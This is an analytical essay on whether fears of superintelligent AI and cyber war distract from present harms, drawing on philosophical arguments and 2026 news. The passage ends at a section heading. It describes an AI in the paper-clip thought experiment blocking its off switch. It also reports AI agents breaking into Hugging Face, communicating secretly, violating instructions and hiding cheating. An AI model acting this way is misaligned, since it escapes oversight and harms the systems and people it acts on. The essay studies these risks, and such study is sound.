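# Whether worrying about superintelligent machines and cyber war is a useful response to an uncertain future

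## The two fears and the claim that they are wasted effort

Superintelligent machines and cyber war are two of the largest dangers that people expect from computers. Nobody knows how likely either one is, and people disagree about how much effort to spend on them now. A common argument against spending any is that the future is uncertain, so time spent on either danger is taken away from adapting to changes already under way.

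The complaint that these fears are a distraction is at least ten years old. In *10 trends for the future of warfare*, Kaspersen, Eide and Shetler-Jones (2016) observed that killer robots and cyber battles had moved from films into government papers, and asked whether the sensation was distracting people from technology's wider effects. A writer for the World Economic Forum (2017) argued that long-term forecasting is becoming obsolete and that people will cope better once they accept that. The science writer Philip Ball made the complaint about artificial intelligence (AI) in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). In *AI and Cyber* (2025), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Tom Johansmeyer says he thinks that alarm about AI is repeating the earlier alarm about cyber war, and that it competes for attention and resources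 with problems such as food security and natural disasters. Philosophers call this the distraction argument, as in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025).

### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with a 2014 book, and Robert Hart retells its best-known thought experiment in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*. Somebody gives a very capable machine the job of making as many paper clips as possible. The machine acquires more metal, energy and computing power so that it can make more paper clips. It also keeps people away from its off switch, because it can't make paper clips once it is switched off. It ends by turning everything within reach into paper clips, including people. The machine does all this without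 malice. The physicist Stephen Hawking made the same point in 2015 with the example of engineers who have nothing against ants but flood an anthill while building a dam.

The phrase "superintelligent robots" is therefore slightly misleading. The robot in the *Terminator* films is strong and armoured but not extremely intelligent, and TechCentral's *Our machines could one day threaten us* (2014) says extreme intelligence is the thing to worry about. The machine in the paper-clip story would not need a body if it could order goods, write software and persuade people.

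The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, holds a very strong form of the fear. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), it expects human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's understanding. It argues that machine ability does not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that a machine that powerful with wrong goals is lethal. Each step needs its own defence, because a reader who rejects one of them can reject the conclusion.

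The word "superintelligence" recently gained a second use in the United States. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That definition includes programs nobody expects to cause extinction, such as one that suggests films. The fear discussed here is of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

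### Cyber war

A cyberattack is any hostile intrusion into computer systems or disruption of them, whether by a state, a criminal or a machine. Cyber war covers only attacks by one state on another's computer systems that do harm comparable to armed force. Experts dispute what counts as cyber war, and Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations in the British Secret Intelligence Service, doubts that anybody really knows what the term means. In Inkster and Kelloway (2025), *How much should the UK worry about cyberattacks?*, Inkster says it is misleading to treat cyber war as separate from other warfare, since both sides in Ukraine run cyber operations as part of a larger fight.

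The usual scenario concerns critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot do without, such as power, water, hospitals and payments. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with a scenario set in 2030 in which the power fails across the United States. People cannot withdraw money or buy food or petrol, flights are grounded, traffic lights and telephones stop working, and hospitals have only limited backup power for their ventilators. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, estimates that an attack on the grid would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage.

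Real events are harder to classify. In July 2026 a coordinated attack by hackers hit water systems in several American states. Some utilities switched to manual operation and told customers to boil their water, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). This was a cyberattack, but calling it cyber war requires showing that a state was behind it and that the harm was comparable to that of armed force.

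A single event can also raise both fears. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run four times at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Participants wanted quite different responses depending on whether they thought the attacker was China, a terrorist group or a machine. The attack could count as cyber war only if a state had launched it.

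### How far apart the two fears are

Writers often mention these dangers together, but the two differ enormously in size. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Extinction alone is too narrow a definition. One reason, which Greaves gives in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, is that humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early.

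Superintelligence is an existential risk if the people who fear it are right, but cyber war on its own almost certainly is not. *Existential Risks*, the paper that gave the term its standard definition, classes even a world war fought with conventional weapons as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover from it. A week without electricity could kill a great many people, but it would be a far smaller disaster than that. The survival of the species is therefore a reason to work on superintelligence, while preparing for cyber war has to be justified as preparing for an ordinary, very bad disaster.

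### The changes already under way

The claim contrasts these fears with present change, which covers at least work, media, surveillance and everyday cybercrime. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that until September 2026, much of the American backlash against AI concerned "tangible costs": lost jobs, data centres, power bills and deepfakes (fabricated but lifelike images or recordings of people). Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists harms including the spread of surveillance, wrongful arrests made by police with the help of AI tools, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. Ball adds fraud and the violation of artists' copyright.

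Inkster believes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spends the great majority of its time on everyday cybercrime involving ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. In *Jaguar Land Rover to M&S*, Ciaran Martin, who used to run the centre, discusses a cyberattack that stopped a carmaker's production lines.

All of these are immediate harms, meaning damage that technology does now. "Present change" is a broader term that also includes changes people must adapt to that are not damage. For example, a phone that helps diagnose an illness changes what doctors do and how medical schools should train them, and a health service can handle that change well or badly.

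Present harm and feared disaster are not as separate as critics of these fears assume. In October 2026 hackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets and heated the cabinets, some of them to 122°F (50°C). The food spoiled, and some shops reported fires. A shopkeeper would call that a present problem. According to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who heads the AI company Elicit, took it as a reason to warn of worse. An engineer who secures those controllers is working on both problems.

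### Three meanings of worry

"Worry" can mean a feeling, public attention or preparation, and the complaint changes its meaning with the word.

The feeling of worry belongs to one person. MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Philip Stupak, a former White House cyber official, told a conference in October 2026 that water was what "kept me up at night". Public attention is what newspapers, legislatures and research funders look at. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Within two days, Axios reported, politicians of both parties in Washington had taken up his warning. Preparation is what people do before a danger arrives to make it less likely or less damaging. Participants at the conference where Stupak spoke asked for money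 for training, regular exercises and security improvements at water utilities.

Any of these can occur without the others. A person may lie awake over rogue machines and do nothing about them. Every spring, a grid operator may calmly rehearse restarting the grid after a blackout, because the rules require it. A danger may also fill the front pages for a month without changing anyone's budget.

The claim that worry is time lost may be true in one sense and false in another. A front page has limited room, so a story about extinction displaces another story. Whether a person's concern is limited in the same way is a question for psychologists. Whether preparation takes resources from other problems depends on the measure. Tested backups protect a hospital against both criminal gangs and hostile states, so preparing for one threat takes nothing away from preparing for the other. By contrast,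 a specialist laboratory for studying superintelligence employs people who could have been studying wrongful arrests.

Critics of alarm often make the claim in all three senses at once. *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024), a short commentary from Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, argues that doomsday language heightens fear, distracts attention from more urgent priorities, and fails to encourage preparedness. These are separate claims, and proving one would not prove the others.

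### When a worry is useful

A worry is useful if and only if it changes what people do, the change reduces harm, and preventing that harm does more good than the best other use of the same effort would have done.

Stuhlmüller thinks it plausible that AI-powered attacks will hit power, finance or water within a year, and advises households to prepare for two weeks of disruption with cash, stored drinking water, and backup power and internet access. Readers who feel alarmed but buy nothing gain nothing from the warning. Storing water costs very little and would plainly help. It would help just as much after a storm, which makes it a no-regret measure, a precaution worth its cost even if the feared event never happens. Some of the backup equipment Stuhlmüller suggests could cost thousands of dollars, and a family with a leaking roof would probably do better to spend that money on the roof.

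Worry can also change behaviour for the worse. Johansmeyer fears that governments which treat AI as a military threat too early will turn to deterrence and provoke the escalation they wanted to avoid. If that is right, the fear is not useful even though it changes what people do.

A scenario may be frightening and possible but still be a poor guide to action. GovAI considered whether AI developers should adopt costly precautions once their systems could help cause the $100 billion blackout, and concluded that they should not use it as a trigger. It reasoned that a system that let unskilled attackers do so much damage would probably already pose worse dangers elsewhere, and that the most capable states may not need its help. GovAI thought a $10 billion attack might be a more useful threshold, but that the larger scenario was still worth studying to understand smaller attacks.

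Most disputes are about how much effort the worry takes away from other problems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) grants that superintelligence might come and might be extremely dangerous, but still puts more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. People who try to settle this sort of disagreement by calculation usually compare expected losses, which requires multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability.

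### Risk and uncertainty

People often don't know the odds of a future event. Economists and philosophers call this uncertainty and distinguish it from risk, where people know the odds. Rakow (2010), in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, traces the distinction to a 1921 book by the economist Frank Knight.

Someone who bets on a six with a fair die faces a risk, because the chance is known to be one in six and a thousand throws would confirm it. Leaving a steady job for a company founded last month involves uncertainty instead. It is worth asking about the founders and looking up how often new companies fail, but neither gives the odds for this company. Most decisions in life are like this. Hansson (2004) holds in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that the only clear cases of known odds are textbook ones with dice and coins, and that people who treat the odds of a real decision as known have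 chosen to simplify it.

The odds of a ransomware attack on a medium-sized company can be estimated fairly well, because such attacks happen often enough for insurers to count. The odds of cyber war are much harder to estimate. For superintelligence there is nothing to count, so the published figures only express how strongly somebody believes something, and the word "risk" in "existential risk" is used loosely. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has said 10% within twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50%; Bensinger and colleagues quote both. Ball complains that Hubinger's figure seems to have no basis, and *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, favours examining the pathways to catastrophe over quoting figures that merely look precise. These are fair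 criticisms of the numbers, but they don't show that the danger is small, since unknown odds could be high.

Uncertainty about the future could just as well be a reason to prepare for several futures, so it doesn't by itself support the everyday complaint's conclusion that people should attend to the present. The World Economic Forum writer who declared long-term forecasting obsolete also recommended strategic foresight and scenario planning, which involve imagining futures that may never come.

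### Evidence that could bear on the question

Theory can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, for instance whether limited attention must mean less action on present harms, but only measurement can show how large any effect is. The three meanings of worry call for different measurements.

In survey experiments, researchers randomly assign people to read either a text about extinction or a different text, then ask everyone how much present harms concern them. A difference between the groups would show that one worry displaces another in people's feelings, at least for the few minutes the survey lasts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even a clear result would leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. Counts of news stories, research papers and public money are more direct evidence of that, but nobody can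 observe the same year without the fear in it. If attention to both subjects rises together, attention to one of them might still have risen faster without the other.

Earlier scares, such as the year-2000 computer bug, show how people responded to a danger and what followed, but a disaster prevented by good preparation looks much like a false alarm afterwards. Old warnings are easier to check if they name a date. Martin (2025), in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?*, recalls a 2010 cover of *The Economist* with a city skyline under attack, and the American defence secretary Leon Panetta's talk of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". A run of failed predictions should lower trust in the people who made them, but it is weaker evidence about whether a rare event will happen. A house that has stood for thirty years without a fire is still worth insuring. Past attacks show which defences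 held and the least that attackers can do, but not how much worse an attack could be.

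## The argument that the fears distract from present change

Most people who make the distraction argument make it in newspapers and interviews, where they have little room to set out the steps. In January 2025 Torben Swoboda, a philosopher at KU Leuven in Belgium, and six colleagues tried to supply them in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They collected what critics had said in the press and turned it into two premises and a conclusion:

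1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: (a) it increases hype about AI and investment in it; (b) technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves; (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; (d) politicians aim their legislative proposals at AI that may exist one day.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
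3. Therefore, talk of existential risk from AI distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. But premise 1 asserts all four effects at once, which makes it too easy to refute. Someone who finds that (a) doesn't occur has refuted the premise as written, even though (d) alone might be enough to cause distraction. It's fairer to treat the effects as four separate arguments.

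Showing that fear of extinction is a distraction also doesn't show that people should worry about it less, which is what most critics want to say. Fire drills distract offices from their work, but most people still think offices should hold them. Critics must also show that the lost work on immediate harms would have done more good than the attention to extinction does, which depends partly on how likely extinction is. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, complained in April 2024 that dramatic talk of existential threats takes the focus away from things that matter now. In the same answer, she called the idea that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Her complaint depends heavily on that judgement, since someone who thought extinction likely within ten years would hardly call it a distraction.

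### The four effects in 2024 and in 2026

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They mostly answer no. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the group has a stake in the dispute. Their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and some of it is now out of date.

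A June 2023 editorial in Nature gives the fullest account of how fear might feed hype. Nature argued that fear of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment rose sharply. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They think the success of the chatbot ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would have both excited investors and alarmed everybody else. That is plausible for 2023, but it is poor evidence about how investors reacted to the warnings of 2026. Swoboda and colleagues also reply that a person can warn of catastrophe without imagining an all-powerful machine, such as when AI helps somebody make a biological weapon. This doesn't answer the editorial, which was about the all-powerful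 machine.

The group points out that academics, politicians and philanthropists, not only executives, signed the best-known public statement on extinction. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries because they have money and power, and in tobacco and energy they did so while playing down the risks. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. This fits the explanation, since Altman evidently didn't need to sound alarmed to have influence. It also suggests that an executive's public warning doesn't reliably show what the company will ask for in private.

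The group's answer about how companies frame the debate is now its most outdated. In 2024 the group could say there was little evidence that companies were steering discussion towards future risks. Google's chief executive had just called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable", which suggested that the company was worried about its current reputation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was saying that current problems deserved full attention. By November 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, was writing that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Andrea Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had by then called for "pacing" AI development.

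Swoboda and colleagues predicted that a company talking up future dangers would risk more regulation, because the talk would worry politicians. The prediction has held up, as members of Congress answered Wang's post with demands to rein in the laboratories and ban superintelligence.

The evidence on legislation came largely from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing partly that it overlooked smaller systems that might do as much damage. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The group concluded from this that politicians were not fixated on the future. But on 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in the United States.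 Miotti, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban, reports both with approval. Effect (d) therefore now exists, though only in proposed laws. It would distract only if the same politicians would otherwise have worked on deepfakes or biased hiring, and introducing a bill takes far less of a legislature's time than passing one.

The reply to premise 2 has held up better. Even if all four effects occur, work on immediate harms need not shrink, because one measure can address both those harms and extinction risks. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent the extinction threats. Requiring companies to let outsiders test a system before release, for example, might catch both biased systems and dangerous ones. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some choices conflict. Someone worried about bias may want to spend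 money on cleaning the data a system learns from, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves nothing.

They conclude that the distraction argument lacks empirical support, citing among other evidence a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI's present harms had held steady or grown. That conclusion is reasonable given the evidence they had, though nobody could observe how interest would have changed over the same years without the talk of extinction.

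### Whether the fear serves the companies

Critics who call the fear a distraction make two complaints. One is that attention is limited, so stories about extinction displace stories about wrongful arrests. The other is that the fear benefits the companies that build AI. Either could be true without the other. A company could profit from alarm, for example, even in a year when coverage of wrongful arrests doubled.

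Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, made the second complaint in June 2023. Gebru regards talk of existential threat as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies, and doubts the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. Nature's writers objected that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists control the debate. Ball takes this further in an essay for Prospect in autumn 2026, which quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed" in news about AI. Ball argues that reporters treat people inside the industry as authorities whether they promise wonders or doom, and label everyone else a sceptic. On this view, it's a mistake to argue over whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%, because the industry already benefits when the public accepts that its products are that powerful.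 Ball has also argued that people who work in the industry are less reliable commentators on AI because of it, since most of their predictions have been wrong.

A company could gain in two ways from telling people that its product might kill them. In The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, a commentator argues that hype about AI's unprecedented power creates awe that attracts funding. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that alarm from inside the industry makes AI seem inevitable. People then stop asking whether anyone should build the technology and start asking how to build it safely, which makes the company the obvious place to go for advice.

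Fears about superintelligent machines can shift blame away from the people who build them. The Contrarian borrows Dan Davies's phrase "accountability sink" for something that lets people pass responsibility along until it disappears. Discussing what a future machine might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now. A columnist for ITWeb gives the example of saying that an AI system has "gone rogue", which makes a failure of design or supervision sound like the act of an independent machine, although people gave the system its permissions and access. This could happen even if everyone who warns of superintelligence is sincere, so the usual reply that the warnings are sincere does not refute the argument.

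The claims about motive are shakier. Jacob Coxon, whose warning set off the alarm of September 2026, left Anthropic to give it, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. And not everyone in the industry promotes the fear. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called it the creed of a "doomsday cult" with no basis in technical reality, according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026).

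A deeper problem with explaining the warnings by self-interest is that the explanation seems to fit whatever companies do. Defector says that alarmed insiders overwhelmingly don't want AI development to slow down. When company leaders did call for a slowdown, The Contrarian suggested that it might give some of them more time to build up profits before selling shares to the public. Both suspicions may be correct about particular people, but if opposing a slowdown and calling for one both count as proof of selfishness, neither is much evidence of it.

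Companies and others with money can benefit from the distraction argument as well as from the fears it criticizes. Townhall, a conservative outlet, follows Sankar's remarks with a list of real AI risks, including fraud, deepfakes and biased outputs, then argues that existing law often covers them and that Congress should be wary of building a "permanent regulatory empire". Clegg called for full attention to current problems while he was an executive at a company building large AI models. *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems*, in Arc Digital, instead describes apocalyptic fantasies as convenient for people who oppose proven remedies.

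None of this settles whether the danger is real, since locksmiths profit from the fear of burglars and burglars still exist. Motive matters more for deciding whom to believe and what to ask for in return. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *Expert Comment* that if companies say that what they are building could be an existential danger, the people who help to pay for it should ask for more in return than the prospect of a bigger economy. A person can agree with that whether or not they believe the warnings.

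### Whether attention is limited

The argument that attention is limited does not assume that anyone is distracting the public on purpose. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) lists nuclear war, terrorism, financial meltdown, climate change and pandemics as dangers that people used to worry about. He suggests that the most dangerous risks are the ones people stop watching because they are busy worrying about something else. On this view, the fear of superintelligence distracts from other possible disasters as well as from present harms. A commentator in Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* is concerned that it distracts from AI disasters that would fall short of extinction. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London quoted by Ball, says that if governments write rules around a fantasy about the future, "we lose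 sight of where the real power lies" and give up on governing the technology that exists.

This worry predates ChatGPT. In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars about the stories people tell about AI (*Expert views about missing AI narratives*, 2022). The scholars thought the dominant stories, which present AI as either a threat or a miracle cure, distract the public from what the technology can currently do. As Chubb and colleagues acknowledge, the study records specialists' beliefs about the stories. It didn't measure the stories themselves or anyone's attention.

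Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), responding to Hinton's departure from Google and to the open letter, urged people to notice when someone dresses up science fiction as science, and to attend to today's problems instead. They pointed out that experts had been warning of those problems for years. Their "instead" assumes that people have to choose. Written out in full, the argument from limited attention makes several assumptions of that sort:

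1. The people who could reduce immediate harms have only so much attention.
2. Talk of superintelligence or cyber war takes up some of it.
3. Without that talk, they would have given the attention to immediate harms.
4. Attention to immediate harms leads to action that reduces them.
5. That action would do more good than whatever the talk achieves.
6. Therefore the talk does more harm than good.

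The first premise, that attending to one threat leaves less attention for others, is plainly true of an individual and roughly true of a parliament. Psychologists call this idea the finite pool of attention. The third premise is much harder to establish, because attention taken away from these fears may not go to present change. A reader who skips an article about extinction may read the football results instead, and a minister who cancels a summit on superintelligence may hold one on trade. Experiments in Zurich have tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms, but that measures their feelings, not where their attention goes.

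The fifth premise again raises the question of how large the rare danger is. Harford cites new forecasts, made by AI systems, that put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by then at 8.5%. He leaves readers to decide whether these figures are reassuring. If the true figure for AI were close to 5%, AI would account for more than half of the total risk, and it would be odd to call it a distraction from the other causes.

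Thomas Rid, a scholar of war, has made a similar argument about cyber war. He argues that talk of war draws attention away from the espionage and sabotage that states already carry out.

Both sides tend to cite counts of news stories or research papers, but the same counts can support either side. Suppose newspapers print 100 stories about AI in one year, 80 of them about immediate harms. The next year they print 200, of which 120 are about immediate harms. A critic of the fears can truthfully say that the share of stories about immediate harms fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, and a defender can truthfully reply that the number of such stories rose. The number would have fallen only if the share had dropped below 40%.

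The rise from 80 to 120 doesn't refute the critic, though, because the counts don't show how many stories on immediate harms newspapers would have printed without the fear. If coverage of AI was going to double anyway and the share would otherwise have stayed at 80%, they would have printed 160, and the fear prevented 40 of them. But if total coverage would have stayed at 100 stories had the fear not drawn reporters to the subject, then the fear added 40 stories on immediate harms.

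Whether the number or the share of stories on immediate harms is more informative also depends on whether the total can grow. A newspaper's website can carry another hundred stories, so the number is more informative there. A front page has a fixed amount of space. If it has room for ten AI stories a month and the share on immediate harms falls from 80% to 60%, it loses two stories on those harms. Ministers' time and the seats on a regulator's board are more like the front page. Stilgoe's complaint is about the work of governing, so a rising count of articles is a weaker answer to it than to a complaint about newspapers.

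The fear can also increase the total attention paid to AI. The Contrarian's writer thinks the industry profits from the alarm, but still counts it as good news that the latest wave has led more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation. There is a bipartisan bill in Congress, though it was stalled as of autumn 2026, and states and cities have taken new action.

### "If" and "then"

Alfred Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) gave the argument its most careful philosophical form, well before the current debate. Nordmann was writing about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and about ethicists who were debating whether people would have a right to the immortality it might bring. Their arguments began with an "if" about some possible technology and ended with a "then" about what people must do now. For example, if it becomes possible to extend life indefinitely, then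 anyone who objects to the research is letting people die. By the end of such a sentence, the listener has forgotten the "if" and treats a remote possibility as a reason they must act now.

Nordmann shows how easily people can see a trend in numbers where there is none. In 2002, a device that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating could transmit 2 bits a minute. Four years later, the figure was 40 bits, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop noted that at a similar rate of progress such devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. The minutes didn't claim that this rate would continue, but nobody needed to, because everyone at the workshop was used to the idea that computing improves exponentially. Nordmann objects that no trend led from spelling by concentration to transmitting thoughts, so there was nothing to extrapolate.

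One of Nordmann's targets was an early argument by Nick Bostrom about intelligent machines. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, seemed at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, so it was important to consider that people might build intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann thinks this gets the burden of proof backwards. People who want action on global warming had to produce evidence that the warming was real, but Bostrom was asking for attention because nobody could rule the machines out.

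Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource that people waste on incredible futures. While ethicists debated machines that read thoughts, few examined deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment in which implanted electrodes relieve tremor or depression but can also change a patient's mood.

Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied in defence of speculation. She argued that if ethicists may discuss only what already exists or is very likely, scientists get no ethical guidance while they are still choosing what to build, which is when it would help most. Nobody can decide that a possibility is too remote to matter without first thinking about how good or bad it would be, because a very bad outcome may deserve preparation even if it is unlikely. On this view, ethicists should choose what to work on by where their effort would do most good rather than by how speculative a scenario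 is.

Nordmann and Rip (2009), citing Roache, argue in *Mind the gap revisited* that speculation has an opportunity cost, because the same effort could go to neglected work such as thinking about how remote monitoring will change relations between doctors and patients. They are answering defenders of speculation, who had suggested that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip also want somebody to check the promises of scientists and companies, since few people have any incentive to hold them to account for their predictions.

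The two sides are now closer than they sound. Roache wants effort to go where it does the most good, which includes considering opportunity cost. They disagree about whether to weigh this case by case or to adopt a general rule against speculation, on the ground that people who start speculating reliably forget the "if". Later writers have mostly looked for a middle position. The philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts speculation as part of thinking about future technology, provided that people are clear about how little they know, but declines to call it applied ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation as a way to raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

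Nordmann's criticism applies well to some warnings about superintelligence. "If a machine became far more intelligent than people, it could escape any control, so governments must act this year" has exactly the form he describes, and the listener should ask for evidence about the "if". But Nordmann allowed that some extrapolations are reasonable, and proposed recognising them by whether the vision "underwrites" research that somebody is currently funding. In 2026, unlike in 2007, several of the world's richest companies are paying people to build superintelligence, so by Nordmann's own test it has become a proper subject for criticism in the present. The test justifies asking hard questions about what the companies are trying to do and why anyone should accept it, which is more or less what Ball and Stilgoe want to ask, but it doesn't justify detailed planning for a world that such machines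 have already taken over.

### Whether ordinary human failings are the real danger

Some critics accept that AI could do terrible damage but deny that superintelligence has much to do with it. The essay in Breakthrough Journal points out that software need not be autonomous, let alone self-aware, to cause a disaster. *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a column in TechCentral.ie, names two ways AI might end humanity, autonomous weapons and easier weapons of mass destruction, and notes that the problem in both cases is the people involved.

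Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They use "frailty" to mean ordinary limits and vices, such as carelessness, ignorance, overconfidence and greed, in the people who design, use or regulate AI. In their reconstruction, AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with such failings, so society can reduce the threat by reducing the failings, which it has good reason to do anyway. On this argument, society therefore has little need to spend significant resources on superintelligence scenarios.

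The last step of the argument is the weak one. A good reason to attend to present change isn't a reason to neglect possible catastrophes, since society could work on both. Besides, somebody has to study how a catastrophe might unfold to know which failings matter most, and the argument was supposed to make that study unnecessary. For example, carelessness about a system's access to a laboratory may be harmful in a way that carelessness about its spelling is not.

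The group also doubts that human failings are always involved. Several research teams might each behave responsibly and publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender can call the failure to foresee the combination a human failing, but by that definition every technological accident results from human failing, and the advice to reduce it is just advice to avoid accidents.

Another objection is that people may not be able to overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. If leading experts can be that wrong, relying on better human judgement looks risky, particularly if humanity gets only one chance to control a superintelligence.

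In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Columns in TechCentral.ie and ITWeb both focus on human lapses. The first blames shoddy security, and the second calls for investigators to examine excessive permissions, exposed passwords and poor supervision. Breakthrough Journal also doubts that the agents acted of their own volition, but it reports that they communicated secretly, violated instructions and covered up cheating. Better security might well have stopped the agents, but it would not have explained why they tried to break in. A company that fixed only its passwords would be relying on the next agents being no better at breaking in.

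The argument from human frailty is more persuasive about cyberattacks than about superintelligence, because intruders often get in through a known weakness that someone neglected to fix. According to ITWeb, a US government review board found in 2024 that a major cloud email breach the year before had been preventable, and criticised the provider's security culture. Improving such a culture would help protect against cyber war, and would be worthwhile even if no cyber war came.

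## The argument for preparing for disasters that may never happen

Unlike a better security culture, many precautions are worthwhile only if the disaster they guard against has a real chance of happening. The usual argument for taking them starts from expected loss.

### The expected-loss rule

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cost L, so the expected loss is p × L. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk, by making the disaster either less likely or less damaging. The expected loss then falls to p × (1 − f) × L, but somebody has to pay C as well. Preparing is cheaper than not preparing when

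p × (1 − f) × L + C < p × L

which simplifies to

C < p × L × f

Preparation pays, then, when the probability times the loss times the fraction of the risk it removes is greater than its cost.

A 1% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion, so a precaution that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth $1 billion. If the chance is only 0.01%, the same precaution is worth $10 million. A programme costing $100 million would therefore be well worth funding if the chance were 1% but not if it were 0.01%, even though the disaster would be equally terrible.

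The rule can be useful even to people who don't know the probability. The $100 million programme breaks even at 0.1%, so somebody who thinks the chance is between 1% and 5% can approve it without settling on a figure. The rule helps much less when informed estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, as they often do for superintelligence.

Expected loss probably understates the case for guarding against ruin. Homeowners as a group pay more for fire insurance than they get back, because insurers have costs to cover. Buying it still makes sense for most of them, since losing a whole house is more than a hundred times as bad as losing a hundredth of its value.

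A precaution can pass this test and still be a poor use of money, because the same money might do more good on a present problem. Suppose a government can spend $500 million either to avoid $1 billion of expected loss from cyber war or to improve hospital backups, which would prevent $2 billion of damage from ransomware. If the government can raise more money, it should pay for both. The comparison matters most when the budget is fixed or when both jobs need the same few experts, which is the situation the distraction argument assumes.

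### Putting numbers into the rule

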